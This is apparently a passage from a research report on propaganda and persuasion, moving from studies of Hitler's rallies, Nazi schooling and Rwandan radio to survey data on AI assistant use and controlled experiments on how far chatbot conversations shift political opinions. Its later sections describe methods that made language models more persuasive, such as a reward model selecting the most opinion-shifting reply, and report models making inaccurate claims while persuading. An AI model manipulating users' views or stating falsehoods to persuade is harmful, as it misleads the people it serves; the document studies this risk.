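Hitler's speeches give some idea of how much propaganda changes minds when rivals can reply, since he made most of them while rivals still could. Selb and Munzert identified 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. In those years his party rose from under 3% of the vote to more than 37%, and many historians have credited the speeches for that rise. Several German states had thought them dangerous enough to ban him from speaking in public for two years or more.

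Comparing visited and unvisited counties directly would mislead, because the Nazi Party chose where to send Hitler. He went mostly to places with many voters and, once he began to travel by plane in 1932, to places near an airfield. These were often cities, where the party tended to do worse. Selb and Munzert estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its past vote, its distance from an airfield, Joseph Goebbels's own speaking tours and several other factors. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in each. They also left out counties close to a rally, in case its effect had spread to them.

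Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and very few were distinguishable from zero. In 1930 Hitler's visits seem to have lowered turnout by 2.4 points, mainly at the Communists' expense. Selb and Munzert connect this drop with violence at Nazi events, which would make it an effect of intimidation rather than persuasion. The speeches clearly helped Hitler only in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which he still lost to President Hindenburg. Hindenburg had limited campaigning to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew to 21 rallies. Hitler gained one to two percentage points in the places he visited, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*.

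The study's results rule out that a visit from Hitler could transform a county's vote, but they don't show how much he persuaded the people who came. Suppose that a tenth of a county's voters heard him speak, that two thirds of them did not yet support him, and that he won over a tenth of those. His persuasion rate would be 10%, as high as many in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review. Yet the county's vote would move by only 0.1 × 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.7 percentage points, and estimates like these could easily miss a change of that size.

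By contrast, *Going Viral* (2025), a later study of a different kind of event, found that Nazi marches through Hamburg raised the party's support on average. It used frequent records of votes and demonstrations in the city. After the marches, some neighbourhoods voted for the party in greater numbers, while others turned against it. These opposite shifts would partly cancel out in a county total, which may be one reason the results differ. They also violate the persuasion rate's assumption that a message drives nobody away.

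Open competition seems to have limited the effect of Nazi campaigning. The party gained votes in these years for many reasons, including mass unemployment, but Hitler's visits added little where voters had other newspapers and parties, or, like many Catholics, had priests who warned against the party. The effect was easier to see in the runoff and the spring of 1933, which were both unusually one-sided. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and state violence makes the second harder to interpret.

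### Childhood, and years of teaching

Schools have an advantage over campaigns because they reach people young and keep them for years. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for the effects of Nazi schooling in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. The surveys asked Germans seven questions about Jews, with answers on a seven-point scale. Voigtländer and Voth counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

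About 10% of the people born in the 1930s met this standard. After adjustment for education and other personal characteristics, they were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, 3.6% of whom did. Regime schooling and propaganda reached practically the whole age group, so the exposed share is close to 1 and the persuasion rate is about 0.058/(1 − 0.036), or 6%. This is small compared with the rate for canvassing, but canvassers only had to get someone to vote once, whereas these people still held an extreme view more than fifty years after the state that taught it collapsed, and after decades in which a democratic Germany taught the opposite. Opinions also shifted well beyond this extreme group, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

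Several things weaken the link to schooling. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and sometimes the death of a parent, and comparing birth years cannot separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of lessons. A child born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell, although Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that preschool children already favour their own group. Men born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the regime, but were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of them joined units with very high casualties and died before they could be surveyed. In support, they found that fewer men of that age had survived from places with more anti-Semitic activity. This explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

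They argue by elimination that schools mattered more than other kinds of propaganda. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per person in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its wartime generation became, which left schools and the Hitler Youth as the main remaining channels. This need not contradict Adena and colleagues, who found that radio under the regime encouraged attacks on Jews and denunciations to the authorities. They studied what people, many of them adults, did at the time, and a broadcast may set off an attack without forming a child's beliefs for life.

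Chinese provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, and the government had written down which political views it wanted the books to encourage. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those from the same province who started high school just before and just after the change. Students taught from the new books had more favourable views of how China was governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

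All of the students attended one of the country's most selective universities and had passed exams on the official material, so they knew the expected answers better than most people. An anonymous survey reduces the pressure to repeat those answers but can't remove it. On the other hand, able students aren't obviously easy to persuade, and the new books replaced others that the same government had approved. The study therefore estimates the effect of changing the official message, which is smaller than the effect of having an official message at all.

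The effects of religious lessons also seem to last. West German states once required pupils to attend them, but from the 1970s onwards they dropped the requirement one after another, usually by letting pupils take ethics instead. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (2022), Arold, Woessmann and Zierow compared adults who had gone to school before and after their state's reform. Those who had been free to opt out were less religious, prayed less, went to church less often and were less likely to belong to a church. They also married less, had fewer children and held more egalitarian views about the roles of men and women, but their ethical and political values hardly differed.

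Many pupils kept attending religion lessons after the reform, so the comparison understates the lessons' effect on those who would drop them if allowed. It is also weak evidence about children of devout parents, who would have attended anyway. Still, a pupil with two lessons a week for ten years attended roughly 800 of them, and the effects were measurable decades later. They appear in prayer and church membership but hardly at all in ethical views, which resembles the Lutheran inspectors' finding that villagers were better at reciting the catechism than at living by it.

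A shorter course for adults had a weaker effect. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2021) studied a Protestant charity's programme for very poor families in the Philippines, a mostly Catholic country. In this true experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 6,000 households in 320 communities to four groups. One was offered 15 weekly meetings on Christian belief and values, one received only lessons on health and earning a living, one received both, and one received neither. This let the researchers separate the effect of the religious teaching from that of the practical help.

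Six months after the course ended, people who had been offered the religious lessons were more religious and had higher household incomes. After 30 months, the course's effect on how religious they were had disappeared, but they were still more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic.

These studies can't show whether teaching lasts because it starts in childhood or because it goes on for years, since the children had years of lessons and the adults had weeks. In the German surveys, adding people born in the 1920s, who had spent longer under the regime, barely changed the average rise in hostility, which was 0.37 points instead of 0.35. Extra years may have added little beyond some point, or the younger children may have been easier to influence and so needed fewer years.

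### Building on what people already believed

Where children grew up mattered greatly. Voigtländer and Voth compared the survey answers with election results from 1890 to 1912, when several German parties campaigned mainly against Jews. In places where those parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. The estimates imply a gap of about 8 points where the parties had averaged 10% of the vote. The regime taught much the same lessons in both places, but more children accepted them where many adults already agreed.

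Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern for radio. Broadcasts against Jews were most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and they backfired where anti-Semitism had been low. A uniform broadcast can't avoid this, because everyone hears the same message, including the people it repels. An adaptive persuader could in principle offer each person a version closer to their existing beliefs. That would avoid some of the backlash, though it might also reinforce views more often than it changes them.

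These patterns have more than one explanation. People may accept a message more readily when it confirms what they already think, as Voigtländer and Voth suggest. Or parents and neighbours in such towns may have repeated the message at home and punished doubt, in which case children's own prior beliefs mattered less than the people around them. Voting records from 1890 can't show which explanation is right because they describe whole towns rather than individual children.

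Researchers disagree on the same question about the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM encouraged hatred of Tutsi for months beforehand and called for killing during the genocide. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) compared villages that could receive RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal, and measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted for it. The study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station.

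In an earlier version of the work, published under the name Yanagizawa, full radio coverage raised violence in a village by 65 to 77%. The two figures are compatible if most of the violence happened in places with poor coverage or none. So a message can have a large effect on the places it reaches but explain only a small part of an event. On these estimates, about nine tenths of the participation would have happened without the station. The effect was weaker where more people could read, perhaps because readers had other sources of information.

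One objection is that the estimate is based on where RTLM's signal could reach, and few rural Rwandans owned a radio. If people in villages with good reception seldom listened, or if others heard the broadcasts in bars and markets elsewhere, signal coverage is a poor measure of the audience. Judging how serious this problem is would take evidence about how rural Rwandans used radio, not just coverage data.

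The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed convicted perpetrators, also objected that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence, in which war, local officials and armed neighbours pressed men to take part. A commentator in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* found this plausible and noted that Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't disprove it. The method compares villages that were all in the same war and organised killing, so it can show what radio added in that setting but not whether radio would have had any effect in peacetime.

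The way the violence spread supports a social explanation. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. A man could join in because people nearby were doing so, even if he had never heard the station. An experiment that asks isolated individuals what they think after a message would not detect this. Adding up individual conversions may therefore greatly underestimate a message's effect, particularly on extreme action.

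### When a message reaches everyone

Each of these estimates depends on some people having missed the message or received a different one. The persuasion-rate formula divides by the difference in exposure between two groups, so it is undefined when an institution reaches everyone equally. This is why Voigtländer and Voth could test radio and cinema against each other town by town but had to infer the effect of schools, which were everywhere. For the same reason, no one can calculate a persuasion rate for yearly confession in medieval Europe.

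The comparison also misses any effect shared by the whole country. Hitler's speeches made him famous even in counties he never visited, and if that fame won votes everywhere, the difference between visited and unvisited counties doesn't include them. Selb and Munzert think the national effect was small, since most of the press was hostile and the party's own paper sold few copies, but their method can't measure it. A message that reaches everyone may also have effects that a less widespread one can't, because people who know that all their neighbours have heard it may go along with it in public whatever they privately think.

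The total could equally be smaller than a local estimate suggests. A party that sees its rival's broadcasts working in one region can respond, and may have caught up by the time the rival broadcasts nationwide. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's rates mostly come from adding a single message to an existing contest while everyone else's behaviour stays roughly constant, so multiplying such a rate by a national audience assumes that nobody responds.

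The best time to measure a medium's effect is while it is still spreading. Adena and colleagues could study German radio because in 1933 many households still had no set and some districts had much better reception than others. By the war the propaganda ministry's audience was far larger, so researchers have far fewer people without a radio to compare it with.

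## Surveys and usage data: how many people use assistants, and how far they trust them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people alive. For comparison, the Catholic Church counts about 1.4 billion baptised members, many of whom don't go to Mass in a given week. A month after OpenAI's recap, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that this was a monthly count, up 350 million in a year. We can't add the two companies' figures together, because many people use both assistants, and someone who opens Gemini once a month is in Google's count but might not be in a weekly one.

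The companies reported both figures themselves, and they benefit from reporting large numbers. The market research firm Sensor Tower made a roughly similar estimate, that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). None of these counts shows how many people use a fully personalized assistant, because they include people who have turned memory off.

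The best figures on how often people use assistants are from 2025. That July, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or 26 each. In August, Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reported a company figure of more than 3 billion messages a day, or about 30 per user per week. The typical user probably sends fewer, because heavy users raise the average. People also seem to send more messages the longer they use ChatGPT. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an OpenAI article, reports that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. This would be weaker evidence of growing use if the company followed only the people who stayed.

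### Differences by country and age

Use varies widely between countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put it at over half the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Wealth doesn't explain all the variation, at least among young people. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a Digital Wellness Lab survey of nearly 2,850 adolescents, found that 46% in Brazil used chatbots daily, compared with 36% in the United States and 20% in France.

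Older people use assistants less. In February 2026, 54% of Americans under 30 and 53% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots to search for information, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those over 64 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A Gallup survey found that more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use generative AI at least weekly, and that those still at school are the most likely to (Pan, *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*, 2026). If the German and religious-education studies are a guide, an institution that reaches people while they are at school may have effects that outlast its campaigns aimed at adults.

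### What people ask about

Most conversations with assistants have nothing to do with politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. About three quarters came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release. Most of the rest came from LMSYS-Chat, which records conversations on a site where visitors try out and compare models. The smallest collection, ShareChat, holds about 129,000 conversations that users made public themselves. Zu used two language models to classify each user's messages and counted a conversation as political if at least one message was.

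By that rule, the political share was 3.3% in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat. The ShareChat figure is high probably because people like to share political exchanges, so the other two are better guides to ordinary use. For comparison, Zu cites Meta reports that political content made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and later less than 3%.

Zu defined politics broadly enough to include help with a benefits form or a complaint to a public agency. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or roughly one in 600 of all its conversations. The classifier also tended to overcount. In a test set of 3,000 messages, it labeled as political 21% of the messages that human readers considered non-political, and it missed 8% of those they considered political.

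Across the three collections, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, about a quarter involved drafting or processing a text, and 9.4% offered an opinion or argument. Users stated their own position in only 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. This limits what an assistant can learn about a user's politics from political talk alone, though it may infer a good deal from everything else the user mentions. Since most users aren't defending a view when they raise a political subject, they may be more open to the answer than someone who came to argue.

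Politics was more common in WildChat conversations from sub-Saharan Africa (5.8%) than in those from North America (2.3%), and more common in those from authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in those from free ones (3.1%). Zu suggests that people may turn to AI where reliable political information is scarce or censored, but notes that users in places with little access to AI may be unusually interested in politics to begin with.

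For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. Use ranged from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. An online survey misses people without internet access, so the share of whole populations is probably lower. Growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, while use for news wasn't rising in Britain or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026).

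Estimates of how many people ask AI for personal advice depend heavily on the survey's wording. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in the Pew survey, 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) put the share of American adults who used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes" at 27%. Use is unlikely to have nearly tripled in that time, and the second phrase covers much more, such as asking how to word an awkward text to a sister.

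Use is higher among young people. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% of them had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Nearly half of the people aged 11 to 25 surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

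The Gallup respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a single survey can't show whether lonely people seek out AI or AI makes them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Few of them therefore depend on an assistant for all their conversation, and friends can still contradict what it tells them.

Personal matters make up a much smaller share of messages than these percentages might suggest. OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT messages put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%. The figures are compatible because someone who asks once about a breakup and fifty times about spreadsheets counts fully in a survey, though only one of their 51 messages is personal. OpenAI's main categories, such as writing and practical guidance, give no share for religion, since questions about prayer or doctrine would be counted within them.

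The logs leave out some relevant uses of assistants. People who knew that researchers would release their conversations may have kept their most private questions for another service. Zu's data contain no workplace products or companion apps, and they end in 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. Someone who has told an assistant about her life for a year may discuss different subjects with it than a visitor to a test site would.

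### Stated trust and actual reliance

People trust news from chatbots less than they trust news in general. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 37% trusted most news most of the time, a ten-year low, and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. But 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. These figures imply that about a tenth of respondents were users, which suggests that "users" here means people who get news from chatbots, not everyone who has a chatbot on their phone.

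We would expect this gap if people learn to trust an assistant by checking its answers, as Barnes argues, but also if the people who tried AI were those who already trusted it. Countries with more trust in chatbots also used them more, and this link was much stronger than for social media, but either explanation could account for that too. Following the same people from before their first use would help to tell the two explanations apart.

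In American polls from 2024, 22% trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, and 30% rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high. These figures can't be directly compared with the 20% worldwide for chatbots. The chatbot question was about the accuracy of news, while the other two were about conduct, and the samples came from different populations.

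The same distinction applies to AI companies. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measured trust by asking whether people trusted an AI brand "to do the right thing". Someone could reasonably answer no and still believe what the assistant tells them about a medicine. This combination is the worrying one for central direction, because users who believe the answers and forget about the owner won't discount a slanted reply the way newspaper readers seem to discount a predictable endorsement.

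Some people trust AI enough to confide in it. In Elon University's survey, 39% of those who used AI for personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people, and the same share thought it understood them better than most people do. Since this group was 27% of adults, about one American adult in ten has confided in AI this way. They may fear its judgement less than a person's, or may not have considered that a company keeps the conversation, without the rule of silence that bound a medieval confessor.

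Stated attitudes towards AI are a poor guide to whether people use it. Young adults are among its most regular users, yet a survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026) found that they had grown more sceptical of it on several measures. People can dislike or doubt a technology and still rely on it because it is quick.

A researcher could measure reliance directly by giving people some wrong answers and counting how many they accepted. The Reuters Institute's question about links comes closest to this. In 27 markets where 9% of people used chatbots for news, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of the users. The rest usually accept the chatbot's version or check it some other way. The true rate of clicking through could well be lower, because people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

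### A rough estimate of political exposure

How much political talk does the average ChatGPT user have with the assistant in a week? A rough answer needs only three quantities:

political minutes = messages per week × minutes per message × political share

The central estimate uses the August 2025 figure of 30 messages a week and an assumed one minute per message, about the time it takes to write a short question and read a 200-word reply. Nobody measured the time per message, and people often skim. The political share is WildChat's 3.3% of conversations, applied here to messages. Political conversations are longer than average, but most seem to contain only one or two political messages, so the two errors partly cancel.

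| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per user per week | 26 | 30 | 45 |
| Minutes per message | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Political share | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Political minutes per week | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

The high column adds 50% to the number of messages, in line with Friar's figure for people six months after signup, and uses the political share from sub-Saharan Africa. The low column uses the North American share. On the central estimate, a user spends about 50 minutes a year on politics, broadly defined, including two or three minutes on elections.

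People differ widely around the average of one minute a week. If a tenth of users account for all the political talk, they average ten minutes a week. People on the far left and far right are also more likely than others to use chatbots for news. Someone with strong views is probably harder to convert, though perhaps easier to push further in the same direction.

Political talk also clusters around events. Zu found that when the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump, the political share of American conversations in WildChat rose by 3.9 percentage points and users became more likely to state a position. But this rise came after voting had ended, and the weeks before an election would matter more to an owner who wanted to swing it.

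The estimate is still well above the figure for one famous propaganda campaign, the Four Minute Men. Their four-minute speeches drew 314 million attendances over 18 months, or about 1.3 billion minutes of listening. By this estimate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users spend about that long on political talk every week. That is about a minute per user, compared with about nine seconds a week per American for the speeches. But every speech argued for the government's war effort, whereas the time counted as political on ChatGPT may be spent on something like explaining a tax form.

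A half-hour television bulletin lasts as long as 30 weeks of political talk with an assistant, at a minute a week, or as long as the average user's messages on every subject in one week. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that television news reached 52% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey, about five times the share who got news from chatbots. The largest assistants rival or exceed national broadcasters in the number of people they reach, but only heavy users are likely to spend as much time with them as people commonly spend with radio or television.

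Thirty minutes a week is a lot of private conversation, though. It adds up to 26 hours a year, more than a hundred times what a parish priest had with each adult if he heard their confession for ten minutes before Easter. If Barnes is right about how assistants earn trust, the 29 non-political minutes matter too, so counting only the political one understates an assistant's potential influence.

The user starts the conversation and picks the subject, which no propaganda ministry allowed its radio audience to do. An assistant's owner who wanted to promote a war could change the answers given to people who asked about it, but couldn't easily reach the much larger number who asked about dinner, because mentioning the war to them would be conspicuous. On the other hand, people who ask a question usually want the answer, while the Four Minute Men spoke to audiences who had come to see a film.

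A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess whether a news source is reliable. The Reuters Institute found that this use ranked especially high in places with limited press freedom or low trust in news, including Turkey, Hong Kong and Hungary. These users rely on the assistant's owner to be fair to its critics, whereas Germans who doubted their newspapers after Stalingrad could turn to sources that the propaganda ministry did not write.

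## Controlled experiments: how persuasive one conversation with an AI is

Researchers use a fairly standard experiment to measure whether an assistant's answers change people's minds, which usage figures can't show. A participant recruited online rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations." They then have a typed conversation with a language model instructed in its system prompt to argue for the statement, and rate the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat with a model about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for each person's first rating.

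The control group has a neutral chat because people's ratings can change even when nobody argues with them. Someone who answers 62 may answer 58 ten minutes later. Random assignment ensures that nothing about the participants determines who hears the argument. In the studies of Nazi rallies and Rwandan radio, by contrast, the people exposed to the propaganda may have already differed from those who weren't.

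### Training and prompts matter more than size

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. The team, which included several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran three experiments in Britain with 19 models and 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but some people probably took part more than once, since a summary of the published version gives the number as 42,357. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points.

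Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be equal in size. That difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The versions differed in their post-training, and outsiders can't tell what OpenAI changed or whether anyone there meant to make the model more persuasive.

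The researchers also tried post-training of their own. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made them no more persuasive. They had more success training a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's view. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Burtell and Woodside had imagined something close to this in 2023. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only about 0.6 to commercial ones. A small open model that could run on a laptop went from roughly 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

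The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The team compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, and personalization added less than a point.

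Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate.

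The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims were inaccurate slightly more often, but it was no more convincing. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model told to give many supporting facts runs short of true ones.

An assistant's owner controls both post-training and the system prompt, so the owner could use these results to make the assistant more persuasive. A group with modest computing power could also apply the reward-model method to an open model, though it would still have to find people willing to talk to the model.

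### Debaters and canvassers

Until recently, AI and humans looked about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. However, more than half of its comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and many used GPT-3 or its close successors.

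*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. One group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A second group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A third was the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

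| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect against a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
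| AI models | A prompt to supply information | About 12.9 |

The AI led the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

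Debaters and canvassers usually speak, but here they had to type, which is the medium that suits a language model best. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had finished, as they might in a real campaign. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, so the result doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or the family doctor. Still, the AI was clearly more persuasive in typed conversation, which is how most people use assistants.

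### How many claims fit into a conversation

The most likely reason for the AI's lead is that it made more fact-checkable claims per conversation. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. At its normal speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

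The same pattern held across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, where the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far each group moved opinion. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each further claim adds less. Why claims persuade is less clear. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to the listener. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

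Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt it had made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is a problem for Barnes's assumption that people come to trust an assistant by checking it. People can check whether its advice fixed a spreadsheet, but few will check 37 claims about housing policy.

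Claim density may not be the full explanation, for two reasons. First, the coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters did something else useful that a count of claims misses. Second, slowing the AI changed several things at once, and a long reply that arrives instantly may leave people less chance to think of objections.

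The other reason comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested the 2025 study's information prompt on newer models. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 points to 11. When the researchers rated the conversations, they found that suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger changes of opinion, while heavier use of sources and numbers was not. Open rebuttal was associated with smaller changes, though a model may rebut more when a participant is already resisting. Packing a conversation with facts therefore seems to make many models more persuasive, but not all of them.

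### Voters, and a comparison with advertisements

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least where they know the candidates well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one candidate or the other before national elections in three countries. In the United States, the two groups ended 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale running from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so each AI's own effect was only about half as large. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

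The biggest gap was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, a subject few people had thought about. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure and those who talked to one arguing against it ended up 22.7 points apart. Opinions on legalizing drugs in general also moved, but less than half as much, and opinions on cannabis didn't detectably change. A conversation like this one seems to move the opinion under discussion and closely related ones, whereas churches and propaganda ministries tried to teach a whole outlook.

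Facts also mattered here. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation overall, which would make facts seem more important than they are. In all three countries, the AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. An AI system checked the claims and could have been biased itself, but a panel of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans on average agreed with its verdicts on all 80 American statements they reviewed.

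In Canada, people who trusted AI more also changed their views more. Lin and colleagues found this by searching the data afterwards, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, an assistant would most influence the people who already rely on it.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition rates of state residents by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the participant read more than 600 words from the chatbot and also wrote replies. The video therefore had about two thirds of the effect in perhaps a fifth of the time.

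Their second experiment can be roughly compared with the historical persuasion rates. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and everyone in the treatment group was exposed, so the persuasion rate is the measured effect divided by the share who would not have switched anyway. That share should be close to 1, which gives rates from about 12% for Grok 4 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One AI conversation is therefore near the top of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's usual range of 2% to 20%. It does not exceed that range despite a shorter delay before measurement. These participants answered within minutes, while voters in the historical studies often acted weeks or months later.

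### From opinions to actions

An owner or a ruler usually wants people to act, and changing their opinions may not achieve that. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

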